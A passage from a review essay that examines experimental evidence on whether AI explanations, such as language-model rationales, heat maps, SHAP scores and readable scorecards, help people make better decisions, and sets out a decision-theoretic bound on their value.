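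Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those shown only the diagnosis, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. On the scale Haag used to pool experiments, that is an effect of roughly 0.6, far above the average of 0.09. The groups were small, so the true effect could be from almost nothing to about 1.2. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

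Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The clearer difference is that they accepted right advice more often. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors, which may well be true when compared with the list of five diagnoses. They suggest that a list looks complete, which makes doctors less likely to think of a condition that isn't on it.

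The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0 per cent) than when it was sound (90.8 per cent). This did no harm, since accepting a correct diagnosis is the right decision either way, but it suggests that they were not deciding by checking the reasoning.

Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15, so a radiologist who simply copied its answers would have gained five percentage points. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning still did best. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0 per cent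 with the reasoning, 95.8 with the list and 89.6 with the diagnosis only, and the benefit of the reasoning was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues object that this second comparison discards the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

The experiment is good evidence for having a language model reason before it answers and giving doctors the result, but weaker evidence that doctors gain anything from reading the reasoning. A group that saw only the final diagnoses from the step-by-step version would have shown whether reading the reasoning helped.

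### More agreement without better judgement

Marusich and colleagues compared explanations written in different styles. They asked 320 people, recruited online, to predict from a table of facts either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw one that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Its words appeared one by one, as they do in a chatbot.

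Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive, though the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. They also made people slower to decide.

People with explanations relied on the AI more but did not become more accurate. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the time, so relying on it more should normally have brought a small gain in accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found that people with explanations had become less discerning. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is more suggestive than conclusive.

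Participants found out after each of their 20 decisions whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues had argued that explanations become useful once people can compare them with results. Those given explanations still did no better than the AI-only group, which counts somewhat against that argument, although 20 decisions may be too few to learn from. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect a standardised difference of about 0.44 or more, but not a benefit as small as Haag's average.

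*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did find a gain from written explanations. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria advertisements for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none professionally. GPT-5.1 judged each price from the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that its verdicts were right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants saw only the verdicts, and the other half also saw written reasons.

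With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, down from 40.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from about 62 to 65 per cent, which was barely statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

The explanations made people a little more accurate, mainly by making them more willing to accept correct advice. People with explanations still accepted more than six in ten of the wrong verdicts. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong. They suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car, since participants could already see the photographs and specifications.

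### Screening ideas for a competition

The people in the two experiments above had nothing at stake beyond the study. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested rationales on real submissions to a 2024 competition for ideas to make health care more equal. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, ran the competition. Its evaluators first screen submissions, deciding which meet a minimum standard and should go on to the next round. In the experiment, 72 experts connected with the organisation and 156 volunteers from its wider community screened 48 submissions.

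The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, or such a recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions. With AI, they were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission.

The effect of the rationale depended on whether the criterion was objective, meaning that an evaluator could settle it from facts in the submission, or subjective, meaning that it called for a personal judgement. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on an objective criterion, the rationale made no clear difference. When the criterion was subjective, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and volunteers. A likely reason is that evaluators can check whether a submission meets a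 factual requirement, but can't look up whether an idea is good enough.

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended a fail on an objective criterion were more likely to override it, especially when the recommendation came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues take the extra clicking as a sign of closer scrutiny. It may be, but evaluators who already doubted the recommendation had more reason to click.

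The researchers compared the evaluators' choices with those of an independent panel of experts to find out whether the extra agreement led to better decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that evaluators did better with AI than without it, with or without a rationale, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the research, which found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. According to this version, evaluators with rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down many more ideas that the panel would have kept.

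In both versions, adding rationales did not improve the quality of decisions. The versions differ on whether rationales cancelled the benefit of the recommendations, so that claim is less certain. The study judged quality against the panel's opinion, which is a sensible benchmark for a first round. But nobody yet knows which ideas would have improved anyone's health, so an evaluator who disagreed with the panel was not necessarily wrong.

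The consequences of a wrong rejection also matter, and they vary by task. When a competition wrongly rejects a good idea, the idea is lost, while a weak idea that gets through can still be dropped in the next round. Lane and colleagues found signs that rationales may increase the rejection of promising but unconventional ideas, the kind such a competition most needs to keep. In fraud detection, where a wrongly flagged order usually costs less than a missed fraud, more rejections might be welcome.

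### Giving people something to check

If rationales persuade most where people can't check them, one remedy is to show the evidence alongside. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 online workers, who each assessed eight factual claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, the system gave a verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could click to open.

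One group saw no further explanation, a second saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, such as a contradiction between the two documents. To produce the third group's explanations, the researchers used software to identify the conflicting or matching passages that had influenced the model's certainty, then had the model describe them. These explanations are therefore more closely tied to the model's computation than an ordinary rationale is, though the researchers edited some by hand.

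Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. People who had explanations used the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents.

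These findings suggest that people will check when checking is easy, but also that they can end up reading a rationale instead of the evidence it summarises. If the people who trust the AI most are also the least likely to open the documents, the evidence will give the least help to the people who need it most. The usefulness ratings don't prove that the documents made anyone more accurate, though, because people are poor judges of what improves their decisions, as the experiment with news summaries showed.

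The design of the task may also have affected how people used the explanations. In a trial run, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and gave them five minutes at most per claim. The change made sense for a study of explanations, but the trial run showed that some people had little use for the AI's verdict or its reasons when they had the evidence and enough time to read it.

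Most chatbots offer links to sources instead of the documents themselves. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The experimenters had chosen sources that contained correct information, so people may have been responding to a trustworthy name. A link to a poor source, or to a good one that doesn't support the answer, might not stop people from relying on a wrong answer if they don't open it.

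Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they could see inconsistencies within the explanation. This is close to what advocates of rationales hope for, because readers could find the flaw in the text without knowing the answer. It works only if wrong answers tend to come with visible inconsistencies, and a model that writes more coherently would produce fewer inconsistencies.

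The car experiment also tested a different kind of contradiction. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers expected people to become more careful when these disagreed, but they did not. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often than those who did not (80.0 per cent against 70.8) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent against 37.5). The researchers had set the overall verdict to be right 75 per cent of the time whether the two agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants apparently treated the agreement as a second opinion, though both verdicts came from the same model.

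A simpler alternative to a written explanation is the probability that the AI's answer is right. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and two colleagues in which people caught 37.5 per cent of an AI's errors when it gave this probability and 16.2 per cent when it gave a fluent explanation. The first version of the researchers' paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". A revision in August 2026, with a more cautious title, reports that the differences in errors caught across all four kinds of support tested fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single kind works best everywhere. The gap is large enough to be worth testing again, but it doesn't yet show that people should see probabilities instead of explanations.

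Whether people can check a rationale also depends on what they know. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports on a study in which an AI helped people diagnose skin cancer. People without medical training went along with its mistakes, while clinicians spotted more of them. Expertise made no such difference in the innovation competition. Clinicians can check the advice against the skin itself, but experts assessing a new idea have much less to check the advice against.

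### When the model is usually right

People in these experiments tended to accept more advice when they had a rationale, so the rationale's effect on their accuracy depends on how often the advice was right. The table uses rates from the car experiment to show how much this matters. It assumes that people would follow right advice and override wrong advice as often as they did in that experiment, whatever the AI's accuracy.

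| AI right (%) | Correct decisions without explanations (%) | Correct decisions with explanations (%) | If people always followed the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 50 |
| 75 (as tested) | 62.4 | 65.4 | 75 |
| 95 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 95 |

The gain from explanations shrinks from 3 points to about 1 if the AI is right only half the time. Even that 1 point is doubtful, because it depends on the small and uncertain difference in how often people overrode wrong advice. Showing the separate verdicts on photographs and specifications would have made people slightly less accurate with such an AI. The increased reliance that Marusich and colleagues found would also be riskier with a weaker model. The radiologists' result depends on the model's accuracy too, since they agreed more often with advice that was right 80 per cent of the time.

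Explanations would appear more successful with a stronger model. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, they would add more than 4 points, but people would do far better by accepting everything the AI said. In the experiment, GPT-4 alone was already more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had read its reasoning.

Organisations usually keep a person involved to catch the remaining errors, but the evidence on this is less encouraging. At the rates in the car experiment, people would catch about two of the five errors that such a model makes in 100 decisions, with or without explanations. Of every 20 rationales they read from the model, 19 would support a right answer.

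*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what an organisation must pay people to review an AI's work carefully. The required pay rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort checking output that was fine. An organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

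A stronger model can also give people false reassurance. Nour (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, describes MIT research showing that joint decisions can get worse when the person and the AI have the same evidence and the person mistakes the AI's view for an independent opinion. For example, if a loan officer and a language model work from the same file and the model's rationale repeats points the officer had already noticed, he may feel that his judgement has been confirmed, although he has learned nothing new about the applicant.

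We don't know how people would respond to explanations from the newest models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but when they do make one, their explanations may contain fewer clues to it. Marusich and colleagues had newer models explain the same predictions and compared the explanations with GPT-4o's. From this comparison, they expect that people would respond in much the same way, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

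## Does a better explanation lead to better decisions?

Explanations may have added so little in these experiments because they were poor. If so, designers need to make better ones, and they need a way to tell which are better. They can check how faithfully an explanation describes the model, score it with an automatic test, or ask users to rate it. These checks are easier than measuring people's decisions, but they are a useful substitute only if the explanations that do best on them also lead to better decisions.

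### Automatic tests

Designers of heat maps often score them against a box that someone has drawn around the object in a photograph. A map scores well if its brightest point falls inside the box, or if its highlighted area overlaps the box. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, examined whether maps with higher scores helped people more.

Researchers showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw heat maps from the established methods GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. A fourth group saw maps from software that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar photographs with the same label from the classifier's training data. About two-thirds of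 the labels were wrong, half of the wrong ones because the researchers had altered the photograph slightly to fool the classifier.

| What people saw with the label | Everyday photographs (% correct) | Dog breeds (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

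On everyday photographs, people shown similar training photographs did significantly better than people shown GradCAM maps. On dog breeds, people shown similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people shown only the label and its confidence. The similar photographs were often of a breed almost identical to the right one, and lay people could not tell the two breeds apart. These averages also depend on the choice of test photographs. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, similar photographs gave the best results for dogs too.

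The automatic scores were poor predictors of people's accuracy. For GradCAM maps of everyday photographs, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In every other case the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only a few people judged each photograph and the researchers calculated the correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. But the map that doesn't use the classifier did about as well as GradCAM, so there is little sign that people benefited from information about the model.

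Overlap with a box doesn't measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognised sheepdogs by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score badly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used tests that come closer to measuring faithfulness. It compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they hide an input from the model. To hide an applicant's debts from the bank's model, for example, software could set them to zero, set them to the average, or substitute other applicants' debts. Each choice produces different SHAP scores.

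One of their tests removes inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. If the importance scores are faithful, removing the top inputs should increase uncertainty the most. The version that sets unknown inputs to zero did best on this test, but people found it the most confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 43 per cent below average. Across 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations with better automatic scores were no more likely to seem clear or to make people confident.

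None of the eight versions reliably improved people's accuracy compared with showing the same prediction without an explanation, but several made people more confident. The estimates are imprecise. If people judged 80 per cent of cases correctly without explanations, a typical estimate would be consistent with anything from about 74 to 86 per cent with them. The researchers compared the automatic tests' scores with people's ratings of clarity and confidence, not with their accuracy. So the experiment shows that the tests can't replace asking users, but not whether a test might predict accuracy where explanations do affect it.

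### Ratings and proxy tasks

Asking users has its own problems. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same system in a proxy task and a real decision task. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

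In the proxy task, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. They got 64 per cent right whether the AI explained its decisions with similar meals or with lists of ingredients, but they trusted it more when it showed similar meals, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to use that version. In the real task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. This time, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that version. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the version that people liked less in the real task.

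Choosing the explanation that people preferred when using the AI would also have been a mistake. When the AI was right, people were right about equally often with similar meals (78 per cent) and ingredient lists (81 per cent). When it was wrong, they were right 63 per cent of the time with similar meals but only 48 per cent with ingredient lists, which they preferred. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Comparing the churros with four similar meals makes the mistake obvious.

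Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks gave different results because people must study an explanation to guess what the AI will do, but can ignore it when making their own decision. The difference is unlikely to be a fluke, since the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also found that explanations in general raised accuracy, from 68 per cent in the AI-only group to 74 per cent. That gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the AI-only group had just 19 people and the researchers appear to have counted each of their answers as independent evidence.

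Predicting what a model will do is close to an auditor's task, but it is a poor substitute for a loan officer's. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people make these predictions. The researchers had 32 students study examples of a model's outputs and predict its outputs in new cases, then do the same again after seeing explanations. In another version, students saw a case and its output and predicted what the model would do if someone altered the case. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed just by giving the correct answer to each case.

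"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on census data about income. LIME improved students' predictions of the model's output by 11 percentage points with the census data. A method that compares each case with a typical past one improved predictions about altered cases by almost 10 points. These were the only significant gains among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

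The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings did not clearly go with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale could have gone with prediction accuracy anywhere from 3 percentage points lower to 5 percentage points higher. A modest relationship is possible, but the evidence is too weak to justify choosing between methods by their ratings.

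### Random and misleading explanations

If people use explanations to judge a model's advice, they should trust the advice less when the explanation is obviously wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this with 1,058 online workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone who had AI help saw predictions from the same good model. Some also saw a faithful heat map, which mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Others saw a map from a different model that the researchers had trained to depend on background brightness. Another group saw random blotches near the edge of the picture.

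People guessing ages on their own were wrong by an average of 10.0 years. The average error was 8.4 years when they saw only the model's prediction, 8.0 when they also saw the faithful map, 8.5 with the map from the faulty model and 8.7 with the random map. The differences between these last four averages could easily be due to chance. People's guesses stayed about as close to the model's prediction whichever map they saw. They rated even the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the faithful maps. One participant said the model was poor at recognising faces but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

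In this experiment, ignoring a bad map did no harm because the prediction beside it always came from the good model, but the participants did not know that. If the prediction had come from the model that depended on the background, the map would have been a valid warning, and there is little reason to think they would have heeded it. The experiment could have missed effects smaller than about a year. People also did as well without maps as with the faithful map when the researchers introduced the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, with an error of 8.0 years.

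The fraud analysts also did no measurably worse with placebo explanations, which were random, but that may happen only when the real explanations are hard to use. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included perfectly faithful explanations in its comparison. The researchers asked 796 online workers to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb rentals in New York. They had trained one model on New York rentals and the other, less accurate one on Los Angeles rentals. Participants saw each model's most important inputs as a bar chart.

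For two groups the models were simple weighted sums, and the bars showed the weights. These groups chose correctly 50.9 and 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for people who saw random bars. People who saw SHAP explanations chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, but their advantage came mainly from one of two versions of the data, in which they scored 69.5 per cent and people with random bars scored 60.2. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random bars picked the model whose displayed error was lower, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. In the other version, people scored 52.6 per cent with SHAP and 49.5 per cent with random bars. So seeing a model's actual weights did not reliably help these novices choose the better model, though SHAP may have given them some help.

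Written explanations are harder to ignore, and bad ones can do more damage. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and an imitation of ChatGPT whose answers the researchers had written. Thirteen of the answers were correct, but six of those came with an explanation that gave the wrong reason. One puzzle asked which word did not belong, and the answer was "flowers", because all the others were names of flowers. The misleading explanation said that the others were colours.

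Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when a correct answer from the AI came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one. They were not significantly less confident, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that they did not realise the explanations were misleading. But the AI's answer was right, so students who got a puzzle wrong must have rejected it, and they would have had no reason to if the explanation had seemed sound. More likely, they noticed something wrong and blamed the answer, as some of the doctors reading chest X-rays seem to have done.

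The experiment was small, and the researchers call it exploratory. The sound and misleading explanations went with different puzzles, although the researchers say the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier. No group saw the answers without explanations, so the students might still have done better with misleading explanations than with none. Because no real model produced the answers, the explanations were wrong about the puzzles rather than about how a model had reached its answers. Even a faithful explanation of a system that reached the right answer by bad reasoning would have misled the students in the same way.

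### What a correct attribution leaves open

A faithful explanation can also fail to answer the reader's question. As the earlier example of debts and credit history showed, two models can give an applicant the same SHAP scores and still respond differently, even in opposite directions, when an input changes. An applicant who sees that her open credit accounts raised her predicted risk therefore can't conclude that she should close one.

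Suppose a bank's model uses only the number of open accounts, and that applicants are equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five. Two possible models give these risks:

| Open accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk in model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The applicant has three accounts, so both models predict a risk of 0.5. The number of accounts is the only input, so its SHAP score in both models is the whole difference between her predicted risk and the average, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If she closes an account, her predicted risk falls to 0.2 in model A but rises to 0.6 in model B, and she can't tell from the score which will happen. A score of zero would be no safer to interpret, because anyone whose predicted risk equalled the average would get one, even though the model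 uses nothing but the number of accounts.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients (another popular method) and any other method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and when a model simply adds together a separate effect for each input, each input's score must be based on its own effect. Suppose someone uses such scores to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. If the models can take shapes as flexible as those of a neural network, her lowest success rate on any rising model and her lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, because it is right half the time on each.

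This result covers the worst case, and a method that fails there may still work well on the models people actually build, so the researchers also tested the methods on neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at showing which way to change an input and at identifying inputs the model was sensitive to. LIME and other methods that use only small changes around a case sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together instead.

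The bank can answer the applicant's question more directly by changing three accounts to two, running the model again and telling her the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding exactly what someone needs to know, then querying the model repeatedly to find out. Many inputs require many queries, but each answer is a fact about how the model behaves.

### Models that people can read

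The readable models that Rudin recommends would avoid the problem. With a scorecard, the applicant could look up how each number of accounts affects her score, and the explanation would be accurate because the scorecard is the model itself. Rudin argues that continuing to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and describes readable alternatives in criminal justice, health care and even computer vision. One might expect people who can follow a model's calculation to be better at catching its mistakes as well.

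*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether better explanations lead to better decisions in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added or subtracted a fixed amount for each feature. Some saw the whole calculation, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, for some participants and eight for others. The apartments and nearly all the predicted prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's estimates would come from how the researchers presented the model.

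In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Everyone would have done better by following the model more. People who saw the eight-feature calculation made the least accurate estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the apartment far too highly. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the cause was on their screens. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

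Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the strange layout. In a later experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation practically disappeared, which supports their account. But the harm may not be very general. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, and for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the calculation did not stay significantly closer to the model's price in either experiment. The participants were also lay people who priced a couple of dozen apartments, whereas a loan officer who used the same scorecard every day might learn where it goes wrong.

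Rudin's case for readable models rests partly on how they help people other than the decision-maker. A published scorecard lets a defendant's lawyer check the addition and find a wrong entry, and lets outsiders criticise the rules before anyone uses them. These are good reasons to prefer a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, and nothing in the apartment experiments counts against them. But a bank can't assume that its officers will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read it.

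### When does an explanation need to be faithful?

A faithful explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an officer to make a better decision about one applicant. People who saw the apartment model's exact calculation were worse at correcting a large mistake. The highlights that helped people match news summaries to articles did not describe the model at all. An officer can use any true and relevant fact about the applicant, wherever it comes from. She needs a faithful explanation only if she wants to know whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as the applicant's address, because an explanation that left out an address the model had used would wrongly reassure her.

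Whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer matters even less for teaching. The chess explanations that helped players improve would have been just as useful even if the program had chosen its moves in some other way.

An engineer or auditor is asking about the model itself, so a conclusion based on an unfaithful explanation may be false. An imperfect explanation can still be a useful lead if the engineer checks it by changing the suspicious input and running the model again. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a correct score may not answer the engineer's question, as with the credit accounts, and someone still has to recognise the fault that the explanation shows.

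If a rejected loan applicant asks what to change and the bank tells her that closing an account will get her the loan, the model must accept her once she closes it, but she doesn't need an accurate description of everything else the model does. If she wants to contest the decision instead, she needs to know which facts about her the bank used. True information doesn't guarantee a better result in either case, since she may be unable to make the change or to get anyone at the bank to reconsider.

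## How much could an explanation help in principle?

An experiment may find that explanations added nothing because the explanations were poor, because people used them badly, or because no explanation could have improved performance on the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest calculating in advance the most anyone could gain on the task by using the available information better. An improvement of one percentage point is more impressive when the largest possible gain is two points than when it is forty.

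### What a scan is worth

Their method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It starts with a decision task, which consists of the possible actions and states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5. This is a simplification, since few doctors would consider missing a disease as good as leaving a healthy patient alone.

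Suppose 30 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this would average 0.3 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so she should order none. She should order one for a particular patient only if she learns that the patient's probability of disease is above 50 per cent.

She could learn that from a scan. Suppose an ideal reader of the scan would find that 30 per cent of patients have a 0.9 risk of the disease and the rest have a risk of about 0.04, so the average risk is still 0.3.

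| What the scan shows | Share of patients | Average score with biopsy | Average score without | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.9 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.50 | Biopsy |
| Risk of about 0.04 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.50 | No biopsy |

The ideal reader's average score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Reading the scan better can therefore add at most 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 for a doctor who would otherwise order no biopsies. Even someone who knew for certain which patients were ill would score only 0.65.

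In general, the best average score that anyone can reach with a signal *V* is

R(V) = Σᵥ P(v) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | v) u(a, s)

For each possible value *v* of the signal, the ideal decision-maker calculates the probability of every state *s*, then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility *u*. The value of the signal is R(V), the best expected score with the signal, minus the best expected score without it.

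A signal has value only if it changes what someone should do. If the scan had put 30 per cent of patients at a risk of 0.48 and the rest at 0.22, it would still be informative, but it would have no value to the doctor because she should order no biopsies whichever group a patient was in. The original scan would also have no value if biopsies were so dangerous that skipping one scored 0.95. In both cases, helping her read the scan could not improve on ordering no biopsies.

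Guo and colleagues also estimated the value for real chest X-rays and hospital records, and happened to get about 0.12 again. This figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence about doctors, because the researchers inferred the "disease", heart trouble, from blood tests, and a program derived the doctors' supposed decisions about biopsies from radiology reports.

### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation

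A heat map can't raise the best score that an ideal decision-maker can reach if she already has the scan and a model's prediction. A program computed the map from the scan and the prediction, so she could do the same computation herself. She could then apply any rule that uses the map, such as "order a biopsy if the bright area covers the heart", without being shown the map. The map can't lower her best score either, because she can ignore it.

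Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, possibly with random noise, without any more information about the true state. According to *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), garbling a signal cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem. Because the theorem allows for noise, it also covers LIME, which works with randomly altered copies of the input, and it even covers highlights that a program places at random.

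The same argument makes the prediction worthless, because the model computes it from the inputs and an ideal decision-maker who has all the inputs doesn't need it. Yet predictions clearly help real people. So the theorem shows that an explanation of this kind can help only by making up for something the person lacks, not that explanations are useless to people.

Real people lack much of what the theorem assumes. A doctor can't extract all the information in an X-ray, and a heat map might draw her attention to a shadow she would have missed. She may also understand the risks but choose carelessly when she is short of time. A loan officer might see only a risk score and the main factors behind it, without the full application, in which case the factors give him new information. Neither knows exactly how the model behaves. If the heat map is brightest over a label in the corner of the X-ray,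 the doctor has a reason to doubt a prediction she might otherwise have accepted. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside facts, as when a language model looks up an applicant's employer.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) considers the opposite of the ideal decision-maker, someone who knows nothing about the task. It gives the example of an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sport. The alien still can't tell whether the model is right, so it does best to accept every prediction. The two results imply that an explanation computed from the model can help only people who know something about the task but not everything.

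Two kinds of knowledge can make such an explanation useful. One is knowledge of which inputs are relevant. A person may know, for example, that the word "Chicago" should have no bearing on whether a hotel review is fake. The other is knowledge of how an input should affect the output. Someone who believes that education makes re-arrest less likely would distrust a model that predicted re-arrest because a defendant was well educated. In both cases the explanation prompts people to use knowledge they already had, so it can also mislead them if that knowledge is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that the usefulness of explanations depends on whether they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues dispute this.

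### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that researchers can compare. The theoretical value is the gap between the ideal decision-maker's score with all the inputs and her best score without them. In the biopsy example, it is 0.12. The theoretical value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation.

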